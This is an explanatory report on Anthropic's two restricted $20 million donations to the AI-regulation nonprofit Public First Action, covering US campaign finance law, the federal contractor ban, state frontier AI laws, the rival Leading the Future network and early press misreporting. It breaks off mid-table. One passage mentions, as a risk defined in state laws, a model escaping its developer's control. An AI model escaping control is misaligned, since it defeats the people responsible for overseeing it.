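# Anthropic's second $20 million donation to Public First Action

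## The donation and the American rules on political money

On 21 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on AI. The company had given the same amount in February, so its total came to $40 million. Both gifts were restricted donations. Anthropic (2026) wrote that they were only for the group's "public education and policy mission" and could not be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

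The limit matters because Public First Action works with political action committees (PACs), which spend money on elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes it as a bipartisan 501(c)(4) nonprofit with several PACs. American campaign finance law governs where the money may go.

### Three kinds of political group

A 501(c)(4), named after a paragraph of the tax code, is a nonprofit that exists to promote "social welfare". The IRS, the tax agency, counts lobbying for laws related to the group's purpose as social welfare, so lobbying can be its main activity. Helping a candidate win or lose does not count, but the group may do some of it as long as it isn't the primary activity, though it may owe tax on the spending. An ordinary charity may not campaign for candidates at all and may lobby only a little, according to the Congressional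 Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025).

It is unclear how much election work a group can do before that work counts as "primary". Another report by the same service, *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*, lists how to measure campaign activity among the open questions. Whatever the measure, the test compares a group's election work with everything else it does, so a large gift reserved for policy work allows the group to spend more of other people's gifts on elections.

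Super PACs are newer, and court decisions made them possible. Until 2010 federal law barred corporations from spending money in federal elections, and a PAC that wanted to spend more than $1,000 on its own election advertising could take only $5,000 a year from any one person, according to a PBS report from the time, *New political groups face zero spending and donation limits*. In January 2010 the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* and allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections if they did so independently of the candidates. The Court reasoned that independent spending doesn't lead to the trading of money for favours that would justify a ban. A second case, *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, applied the same reasoning to donations and allowed individuals to give unlimited amounts to committees that only spend independently. That summer the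 Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law, confirmed in *AO 2010-11* (2010) that such committees could take unlimited money from corporations and unions too.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in contributions from AI developers and a few of their leaders and investors to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterms. The center wants the whole framework overturned.

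The third type is the PAC a company sets up for its staff, legally called a "separate segregated fund". The company may pay to run it and to ask for contributions. The money that goes to politics must come from voluntary contributions by executives and eligible employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026).

| | Who may give | What it may spend on | What stays secret |
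|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) | Individuals and companies, without limit | Lobbying and policy advertising without limit; some election work, including gifts to super PACs | In general, the names of its donors |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions and nonprofits, without limit, but not federal contractors | Independent election spending without limit; no gifts to candidates or parties | Its own donors are public, but not always the people behind a donor |
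| Employee-funded company PAC | Executives and eligible employees, up to $5,000 a year each | Gifts to candidates, within limits, and independent election spending | Very little: it reports its donors as a super PAC does |

The gap in the super PAC's row comes from the row above it. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name but may not report who funded the nonprofit. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* acknowledges that the original source of the money is not necessarily disclosed. Critics call such money "dark money". Anthropic, however, announced both of its gifts.

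### Two kinds of advertisement

Most of the money in American politics ends up in advertising, and the law cares a good deal about the wording. An independent expenditure, in the definition that the FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* gives, pays for a message that expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, without any coordination with a candidate, campaign or party. An issue advertisement is about a policy. It may name a politician, and may praise or attack that politician, but it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. Suppose that a member of Congress called Jane Doe is running for re-election:

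- Independent expenditure: "Jane Doe stood up to the AI companies, so vote for her on November 3."
- Issue advertisement: "Jane Doe wrote a bill to make AI companies test their models, so call her office and thank her."

Doe's campaign would probably welcome either, but the legal test is narrow. The FEC's *Coordinated Communications and Independent Expenditures Brochure* uses the term "expressly advocates" only for a message that unmistakably urges a candidate's election or defeat.

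If a company, a union or an individual pays for the second advertisement and runs it on television in Doe's district within 60 days of the general election, it falls under separate rules for "electioneering communications", even though it never mentions voting. The FEC's *Independent Expenditures and Pre-Election Communications* (2020) covers these rules. Anthropic's terms plainly rule out the first advertisement, but the second could well count as public education.

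### The ban on federal contractors

Anthropic has also been a federal contractor. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* pointed out that federal contractors may not give to parties, political committees or candidates in federal elections.

The rule dates from 1940, when Congress wanted to stop party bosses from exploiting government contractors. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Contributions by Government contractors* (2014), forbids contractors from contributing "directly or indirectly" to any party, committee or candidate, "or to any person for any political purpose or use". The ban lasts from the start of contract negotiations until the work is complete or the negotiations end, whichever is later, so it can temporarily cover a bidder that never wins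 the contract.

According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024), the ban covers gifts to super PACs and independent expenditures that the contractor pays for itself, but not contributions that shareholders, officers and employees make with their own money. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC Public First in May 2026, which this exemption allows. A contractor may also set up an employee-funded PAC. The ban does not apply to state and local elections, so Anthropic's own terms are stricter than the law on that point.

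*Citizens United* did not change any of this. Contractors have argued that it should have, but the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in *Wagner v. FEC* in 2015, reasoning that the government has a strong interest in preventing corruption in its purchasing.

The word "indirectly" in the statute is hard to apply. A contractor could give to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC, and the super PAC would report only the nonprofit's name. Craig Holman, who lobbies on campaign finance for the advocacy group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that this would still break the law if the contractor had earmarked the money for the super PAC, but that the FEC tends to ignore such violations. Unlike an earmark, a restriction like Anthropic's specifies where the money may not go, but outsiders can't easily check either one.

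Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how seriously to take the ban. Llewelyn Engel, a lawyer who advises on political contributions, wrote for Bloomberg Government in May 2026 that regulators and courts still enforce it strictly. That is a fair description of the courts. For the regulator, *FEC Enforcement Trends* (Brown 2022), from the law firm Holland & Knight, has the best count. It covers the 17 cases with credible allegations that the FEC had resolved in the previous five years, 12 of them from 2022. Nine ended in a penalty. In seven of the other eight, the gift was under $25,000, and the commission seems to have decided that such sums were not worth its time.

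The penalties were also small, at 9 to 24 percent of the unlawful gift, and in all nine cases the contractor got back at least part of what it had given. Brown calculated that the companies' refunds exceeded their penalties by between $20,300 and $915,000. The Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025) reports that the first case over a gift to a super PAC came only in 2017 and involved Suffolk Construction, which paid a $34,000 fine for giving $200,000. It also found that several large contractors, including Chevron and Coinbase, gave to national political committees in 2025 while they or a related company held federal contracts. Some of those gifts may be lawful, because in an earlier case the FEC accepted Chevron's defence that one part of the company held the contracts and another part made the donation.

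Enforcement has since stopped. The FEC has lacked a quorum, the minimum number of commissioners it needs to act, since 1 May 2025, according to its court filing *Notice of lack of quorum* (2026). It therefore could not penalise anyone for breaking the ban when Anthropic made its two donations. President Trump announced two nominations in February 2026, and they were still pending in April. By October the commission was down to two members, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). It still had no quorum at the start of December, after 19 months, its longest such stretch in half a century. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, added that the commission would probably dismiss dozens of complaints.

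### The laws the money is about

The spending stems from a dispute over who should write the rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. By July 2026, three states had written such rules: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

The three laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They address "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without supervision,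 or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

California's law came first, in 2025. It allows 15 days to report an incident and protects employees who blow the whistle. New York, whose legislature rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, allows only 72 hours but has no whistleblower provisions. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give New York a threshold of 100 people instead of 50, which seems to come from the version before the rewrite.)

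Illinois copied New York's deadline and fines, but cut the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. It also went further than the other two states by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. They must publish the auditor's report, with any redactions. Employees get an anonymous channel for raising concerns inside the company.

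Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would remove much of this. The usual argument for it is that a company selling across the country shouldn't have to follow different rules in each state. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine, looking at the same three statutes, sees something close to a national standard. The second description fits these three laws better because their definitions and main duties nearly match, though a developer still has to deal with three state authorities and one state's audits. The states' combined size also supports that description, since lawmakers put their share of the American AI market at roughly 40 percent, as Dougherty (2026) reported from the signing in Illinois. But preemption could reach well beyond frontier safety, to any other AI laws the states have passed.

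The states have left a door open to Washington. All three let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if the state accepts one. Illinois will do so only if the federal standard demands audits at least as rigorous as its own. (California and Illinois are less accommodating to their own cities, which they bar from regulating the same ground.)

Congress has tried several times to preempt, or override, state AI laws. Attempts failed in 2025, and Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that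 would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

A Senate draft that surfaced in September, after Anthropic's second donation, offered much more. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would legally require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In mid-September they had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

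## 2025: two political networks form on opposite sides of AI regulation

Both networks that fought over these laws in the 2026 midterms copied a design the cryptocurrency industry had tried in 2024.

### The Fairshake model

Fairshake is a super PAC that the crypto industry funds to keep its own regulation light. In 2024 it worked alongside two sister committees. *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (Moore, 2024) put the three groups' combined spending at $120 million by late September, more than any other outside group except the main super PACs behind Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

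*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a huge sum of money, punishing candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and spending freely on allies and potential allies in both parties.

The Washington Times (2024) listed Defend American Jobs as the committee for Republicans and Protect Progress as the one for Democrats, while Fairshake itself backed House candidates from both parties. The newspaper interpreted this to mean that the industry cared more about helping allies and removing opponents than about which party ran Congress. Separate committees suit that purpose, since help from a conservative-sounding group is probably less awkward for a Republican in a primary than help from one that also supports Democrats.

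Fairshake owes much of its reputation to two Senate races. In February 2024 it was spending millions against Katie Porter, a progressive Democrat running in California, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024). Porter's campaign called the effort a "scheme to mislead voters", and Porter lost the primary in March. In Ohio the target was Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Defend American Jobs spent $40.13 million helping the Republican Bernie Moreno unseat Brown, by the count in Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*

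It's hard to tell how much the money affected either result. Ohio voted for Trump by a wide margin that year, and many others also spent on its Senate race, the most expensive in the country. But a member of Congress deciding whether to oppose the industry would have noticed that both targets lost. Fairshake also kept raising money. The FEC's *Top 50 Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs) by Receipts* (2026) ranks it first among all super PACs in 2025, with $132.8 million. Leading the Future, then less than five months old, ranked sixth.

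### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025. Republican strategist Zac Moffatt and Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto run it. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a firm that has worked for more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress. Vlasto was an aide to Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and also works for Fairshake. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of an online tracker of industry money in elections, the new network explicitly copied Fairshake.

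The copy is close. A lead super PAC, which has the same name as the network, collects the money. Think Big spends it on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones. By the end of January 2026 the network had entered only two House races, according to the news site NOTUS. It opposed Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had written one of the first state AI safety laws, and supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican. (A further committee, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who support data centres in October 2026.)

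In its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. In practice, it wants a single set of national rules instead of state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

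The network publicly supports some regulation. In May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats who had all called for some form of AI regulation, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted its promise that its candidates would pass a "strong and smart" national framework. But NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. Its opponent Public First Action argues that Leading the Future says it wants a federal standard but privately fights regulation outright, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

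The launch statement can't settle this because it leaves out the main point in dispute, which is what a federal law should require of developers. A federal law with duties like those in the California, New York and Illinois statutes would preserve most of what safety campaigners have won, while one that overrode those statutes and put little in their place would undo it. The network's choice of where to start is suggestive, though. It named New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and the first three later enacted those statutes.

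### What Leading the Future claimed and what it disclosed

At its launch, the network said more than $100 million was "already committed". Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the lead super PAC's FEC filing for 2025, lists about half that amount, nearly all from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million on 22 August through one of the firm's companies, and the filing attributes half to each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on 12 September. The only other donor was a company called Perplex AI, which gave $100,000. Bank interest brought the total to $50.3 million.

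Two more investors gave to the party arms directly. Ron Conway put $500,000 into Think Big, and Joe Lonsdale's company put $250,000 into American Mission. That makes about $51 million for the whole network. (Adding up the three committees' receipts in the FEC's table gives $61 million, but that counts twice the $10 million that the lead super PAC passed to the other two.)

The network's own figures have always been much higher:

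| Date | What the network claimed | What its super PACs disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $100 million "committed" | $25.1 million |
| End of 2025 | $125 million raised | About $51 million |
| Spring 2026 | $140 million | About $76 million by 31 March |

The $140 million figure is from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) is the source for most of the $76 million figure and puts the lead super PAC alone at $75.5 million.

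The network's claimed total covers its nonprofits, which don't report to the FEC, and may also include pledges, so the $74 million gap at the end of 2025 doesn't show that anyone lied. The network claimed to have $70 million in hand, but its super PACs held only $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). If the claim was accurate, about $20 million sat in accounts that outsiders can't see. By its own account, the network had also raised $55 million more than it still had. The super PACs spent only about $1.5 million of that, so the nonprofits must have spent the rest, or donors had promised it and not yet paid. Pledges probably explain a good part, since Andreessen and Horowitz gave a combined $25 million more in February 2026.

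Two of the donations are awkward for the companies linked to them. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, and the Brockmans gave in a "personal capacity", though Transformer points out that Greg Brockman is among the biggest spenders on the industry's side. The AI search company Perplexity appeared among the network's supporters at launch. Transformer describes it as a federal contractor, which would bar it from giving to a super PAC, but says the donor in the filing, Perplex AI, is technically a separate entity. The FEC once accepted a similar defence from Chevron.

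The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, for issue advertising. The lead super PAC gave it $500,000 on 9 October 2025. (NOTUS reported $5 million, but the filing lists only the smaller sum.) Later that month Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it would promote federal regulation and seemed ready to go after politicians who wanted state rules. By November it was campaigning for a "uniform national approach", according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*

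### Public First Action

In late November 2025, Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, announced an organisation called Public First and two super PACs. They presented these as an answer to the industry's $100 million, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Bipartisan Super PAC Network Aims to Put the Brakes on AI*. Public First Action is the nonprofit at the centre of the network. Carson leads the Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, and Stewart leads the Republican one, Defending Our Values.

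Their stated aims are broad. In the launch announcement, they promised to "encourage AI transparency and safeguards". Stewart wanted "meaningful oversight", and Carson spoke of risks to children, jobs, national security and humanity. Stewart has since added the aim of keeping advanced technology away from China, which Leading the Future also gives as a reason for its own programme. In February 2026 the group was asking candidates to state their positions on AI and trying to make AI a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

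The network borrowed Fairshake's party structure. Fairshake and Leading the Future can succeed by making lawmakers afraid to regulate, but Public First Action has to persuade them that regulating is politically safe. In a later fundraising statement, Carson said that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

It may not need to match its rival's spending to do that. The blogger danieleth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that a public fight between two large super PACs would draw attention to AI. Voters would then be more likely to vote on the issue, and politicians would have to care more about what voters wanted and less about donors. The argument depends on voters favouring regulation, which danieleth took as established. Carson made a similar argument in January 2026, telling NOTUS that Leading the Future couldn't "co-opt a complacent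 public" on a technology everyone has a view about. danieleth also expected Public First to have narrower priorities than its rival, which is hard to reconcile with Carson's list.

#### Two super PACs or three?

Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) counts two committees linked to Public First Action, while Transformer counts three. FEC registrations support Transformer's count. Defending Our Values registered on 25 November 2025, according to Citation Needed. Jobs and Democracy's registration number is only 16 lower, so it must have registered at about the same time. According to Citation Needed, the third committee, a super PAC called Public First, registered on 12 December, which explains why the founders announced only two.

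Reuters seems to have counted the committees that back candidates. The third one doesn't. In the first half of 2026 it took in $4.9 million and passed $4.34 million to other committees, according to Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), and it made no independent expenditures. It still hadn't made any by the start of December, by Transformer's count. (Reuters also wrote that the committees "give money to candidates", which super PACs may not do.)

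#### The early donors

The funders of Public First Action's launch remain unknown. In April 2026, Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly known donor. Carson told Axios that month that the group had more than $50 million in cash. No FEC filing can confirm that figure, so it deserves the same caution as Leading the Future's claims.

Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that, according to the super PACs' filings, the nonprofit first transferred money to one of them, $50,000, on 24 December 2025. By the end of February 2026 the transfers totaled about $5.5 million. Transformer reasoned that none of this could be Anthropic's restricted money, so other donors must have supplied it anonymously. This assumes that Public First Action respected the restriction.

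By April, six people had also given directly to the super PACs, including two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most, $500,000. He told Transformer that the rival network's spending had particularly motivated him.

Transformer found it ironic that a group campaigning for transparency from AI companies hides its own funders, and contrasted it with Leading the Future, whose super PACs name all their donors. The contrast is fair for money that pays for election advertising, but not for the networks as a whole, because more than half of what Leading the Future claimed to have raised in 2025 doesn't appear in any FEC filing either.

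### Which body may pay for what

The two networks have nearly the same parts:

| | Leading the Future | Public First network | What it may pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First | Independent expenditures and gifts to other super PACs |
| Democratic super PAC | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy | The same, in practice for or against Democrats |
| Republican super PAC | American Mission | Defending Our Values | The same, in practice for or against Republicans |
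| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action | Lobbying and issue advertising; some election work, including gifts to super PACs |

Donations enter the two networks at different points. Leading the Future's big donors give to its lead super PAC, which funds its two party arms and has sent a small amount to its nonprofit. In the Public First network, most of the known money, including Anthropic's two gifts, goes first to the nonprofit, which can spend it on policy work or, where the donor allows it, pass some of it to the super PACs. When Transformer compared the AI groups in April 2026, Public First Action was the only 501(c)(4) among them sending money to super PACs.

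Either nonprofit can also run issue advertisements about candidates in its own name. NOTUS reported that it then only has to tell the IRS each year how much it raised, but it must also report electioneering communications to the FEC. The FEC's *Public First Action Inc* profile lists the nonprofit as a filer of electioneering communications.

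## February to April 2026: the first $20 million and the limit on its use

Anthropic announced its first donation to Public First Action, of $20 million, on 12 February 2026. The money could not be used directly to help candidates get elected, but neither the company nor the nonprofit had told anyone. For the next two months, much of the press reported that the donation would help elect candidates.

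### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic (2026) justified the gift mainly by the speed of AI's progress. For example, successive models had beaten a very hard test it used in hiring software engineers, and it had redesigned the test several times. It warned that people were already misusing models to automate cyberattacks and might later use them to produce weapons. It also warned that models could take harmful actions that their users neither intended nor controlled. Anthropic saw no federal framework coming to address these risks, and it cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

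Anthropic also argued that few organised efforts existed to mobilise people who understood the stakes, while "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. This clearly referred to Leading the Future, though Anthropic didn't name it.

Public First Action would work with politicians of any party who shared four priorities:

- transparency rules that let the public see how frontier developers manage risks
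- a strong federal framework for AI, and opposition to preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of its authoritarian rivals
- targeted regulation of the most immediate dangers, which Anthropic took to be AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

The two networks clash most directly over preemption. Both say they want national rules, but Anthropic supports overriding state laws only if the federal law is "stronger". Taken literally, that means a federal law only as strict as California's wouldn't justify overriding California's. Transparency was the least ambitious item, since California and New York had already passed laws that require much of it.

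Anthropic expected readers to suspect self-interest. It replied that good AI rules would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would exempt smaller firms. That answers the charge that it wanted to burden small competitors, but the rules could still burden its large rivals more than Anthropic itself.

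The company did not mention a limit on election spending. It described the recipient as a 501(c)(4) that would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, which was consistent with a restricted donation. But Anthropic also complained about the money behind its opponents and wrote that Public First Action was "working to fill that gap". Since most of the known money on the other side was in super PACs, readers could easily conclude that Anthropic was paying for election spending too.

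### "$20 million to candidates"

Many reporters did conclude that. Birnbaum's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, accurately reported that the money was going to a political advocacy group that backed congressional candidates, but the headline left out the group. Rozen (2026), in the Reuters article *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation*, wrote that Anthropic would spend the $20 million to back candidates, "according to a company statement", but the statement contains no such promise.

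Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) was more careful. It described a donation to an advocacy group with ties to two super PACs, and said the super PACs planned to back candidates. Other outlets soon blurred the distinction between the group and the super PACs. A week later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee "backed by Anthropic" was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores, the New York Democrat whom Leading the Future opposed. On 23 February, The New York Times' *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (2026) incorrectly called Public First Action itself a super PAC operation.

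Public First Action's announcements made this mistake easy to make. On the day of Anthropic's statement, it launched an advertising campaign supporting Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Its Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, announced another for Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska. Birnbaum reported that the Blackburn ads would feature her work on children's online safety, and the Ricketts ads his support for keeping AI chips away from China. Rozen pointed out that Blackburn had also opposed an attempt in Congress to bar states from passing AI laws. Both senators therefore fitted Anthropic's priorities well.

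According to *Anthropic pledges $20 million to political group backing AI safety rules*, the nonprofit also planned to raise up to $75 million and support about 50 candidates from both parties, and had already bought six-figure amounts of advertising for the two senators. The Washington Examiner reported that the network's target was $50 million when it started in late 2025. Measured against the $75 million goal, Anthropic's gift looked like more than a quarter of a campaign fund.

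A super PAC paid for the first advertisements about Ricketts, who was running for re-election to the US Senate, while the nonprofit paid for those about Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. The federal contractor ban doesn't apply to elections for state office, so the Blackburn ads would have been easier to fund with a contractor's money. No public record shows that Anthropic's money went to them, and there may be another reason the nonprofit paid, such as that a federal super PAC is poorly suited to a governor's race.

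### How the limit came out

In mid-April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected earlier reporting. An Anthropic spokesperson told the publication that the company had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections. The money was only for educating the public on AI policy and promoting safe and responsible AI. Transformer acknowledged that it, like everyone else, had wrongly assumed otherwise.

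Anthropic, which had a Defense Department contract, disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the federal contractor ban. Before Anthropic donated, the Washington Examiner had warned that the company's money could reach super PACs through the nonprofit. When the newspaper asked, Carson and a spokesperson for the network would not rule out taking Anthropic's money. Anthropic didn't answer when asked whether it would donate.

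If the gift had come without conditions, its legality would have depended on what Public First Action did with it. Suppose the group had put the $20 million in its general account and then sent $5 million of it to Defending Our Values. Anthropic could have said that it gave to a policy group and had no say in the transfer, and a critic could have replied that the company knew the group funded super PACs. Craig Holman's view is that an earmark would break the law, but that doesn't cover a donor who expects the transfer without asking for it. A restriction avoids this dispute, as long as the nonprofit follows it.

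The gift looks lawful on the terms that Anthropic described. The statute forbids contractors to give "to any person for any political purpose or use", and someone could call a campaign for AI laws political. But the FEC's guidance on the ban deals with elections, namely contributions, super PACs and independent expenditures, and federal contractors lobby Congress openly.

The evidence that those terms existed in February comes from two later statements, not from the gift agreement itself. A spokesperson told Transformer about the terms two months after the gift, and in July Anthropic described both of its donations in similar terms. Still, a company with a large federal contract had an obvious reason to set such a limit before it sent the money, and its lawyers would have known the law. The scope of the February limit is less clear, because the spokesperson mentioned only federal elections,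 while the July wording also covers state and local ones. That difference could matter for Blackburn's race for governor.

#### What the disclosure changed

Transformer's report raised the question of who was paying for the election work. The three super PACs in the Public First network had disclosed $3.48 million in election spending. Their filings showed one transfer from the nonprofit, the $50,000 sent to Defending Our Values in December. Carson had told the *New York Times* in February that the group had raised nearly $50 million. A spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, did not answer when Transformer asked whether that figure was for the nonprofit or the super PACs, and would not say how much of the nonprofit's money could go to elections.

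Transformer concluded that the network might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". Within days, new filings made that look too harsh. They showed that the nonprofit had sent the super PACs about $5.5 million by the end of February, more than all the election spending Transformer had counted. If Carson's claim of more than $50 million in cash was also true, the nonprofit had raised at least $55 million, at least $35 million of it from donors other than Anthropic.

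But Transformer was right that the Public First network had far less money ready for elections than Leading the Future. Axios reported that the network's three super PACs ended March with a little under $3 million combined, while Leading the Future's lead super PAC alone had about $51 million. To catch up, the network needed large sums from donors willing to pay for campaigns, and Anthropic's gift could not be used for that.

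The two months of silence may have helped the network. As Transformer argued, the belief that Anthropic was paying for elections made the network look like a serious opponent for Leading the Future. Anthropic was growing very fast, so people also expected it to give many millions more. That could attract other donors and reassure politicians that they wouldn't lose their seats for supporting AI rules. The money could help deter opponents even if it couldn't be spent on campaigns, as long as nobody knew about the limit.

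Transformer offered no evidence that Anthropic or Public First Action planned this. Still, Anthropic could have settled the matter with a short correction during the two months that the largest news outlets in the country ran headlines suggesting it was funding candidates. Its defenders could say that it never claimed to be doing so and isn't responsible for other people's headlines, but that is a weak defence, especially for a company whose first policy priority was transparency.

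### The Gottheimer advertisement

The restriction still allowed Anthropic's money to fund issue advertising, some of which closely resembles campaigning. The best example from these months is the advertising that prompted the *New York Times* headline about an "ad blitz".

On 23 February 2026, Public First Action began a $300,000 advertising campaign aimed at the constituents of Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from northern New Jersey. In December 2025 he had become a co-chair of a new House commission on AI, whose jobs included helping to write the Democrats' legislative agenda on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to The New York Times, the advertisement opened with AI-generated pictures of smiling women on social media and warned that Congress could leave residents exposed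 to harm from AI. It then asked residents to tell their representative to vote against a bill that would stop states from protecting people against AI scams.

Like a typical issue advertisement, the ad addressed a lawmaker with influence over the subject, named something he could do, and ran in February, months before any election. But it also praised Gottheimer warmly. The announcer told viewers that he could make AI serve them and put New Jersey families ahead of Big Tech. Transformer quoted the line "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", followed by a request to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards".

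Replacing "call" with "vote for" and changing little else would turn this into an election advertisement. The cost was also similar. Defending Our Values had spent $262,625 on independent expenditures for Ricketts by the start of December, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), which is less than Public First Action's budget for praising Gottheimer.

According to Transformer, such an advertisement would not necessarily count as political activity for the IRS, because it doesn't directly tell viewers how to vote. The nonprofit would probably argue the same. However, that wording test is the FEC's, and how to measure campaign activity for tax purposes is much less settled. As policy work, the $300,000 Gottheimer campaign would help the nonprofit show that elections weren't its primary activity and so make room for election spending elsewhere, but as election work it would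 use up some of that room.

Nothing public shows whether Anthropic's money paid for the advertisement. Under the terms that Anthropic described, it could have.

Issue advertising is a poor substitute for campaigning in some races. It works best for someone like Gottheimer, a sitting member of Congress whom constituents can ask to vote a certain way. A newcomer in a primary has no vote in Congress and mostly needs voters to learn the candidate's name and the date of the election. To help a newcomer, the network would generally have to use independent expenditures, which Anthropic's money couldn't fund.

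### Can a restricted gift still help election spending?

It can, even if the nonprofit follows the restriction, because of the primary-activity rule for 501(c)(4)s. According to Transformer, the rule is commonly read to mean that election work must stay below half of a group's spending.

Call the restricted money R and the nonprofit's other money U, and suppose that it spends everything within one tax year. Two limits then apply to its election spending:

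- It cannot exceed U, because R is off limits.
- It must stay below half of R + U, because of the tax rule.

The ceiling is whichever limit is lower. With U fixed at $40 million, the results are:

| Restricted money (R) | Other money (U) | Half of R + U | Ceiling on election spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 million | $20 million | About $20 million |
| $20 million | $40 million | $30 million | About $30 million |
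| $40 million | $40 million | $40 million | About $40 million |
| $60 million | $40 million | $50 million | $40 million |

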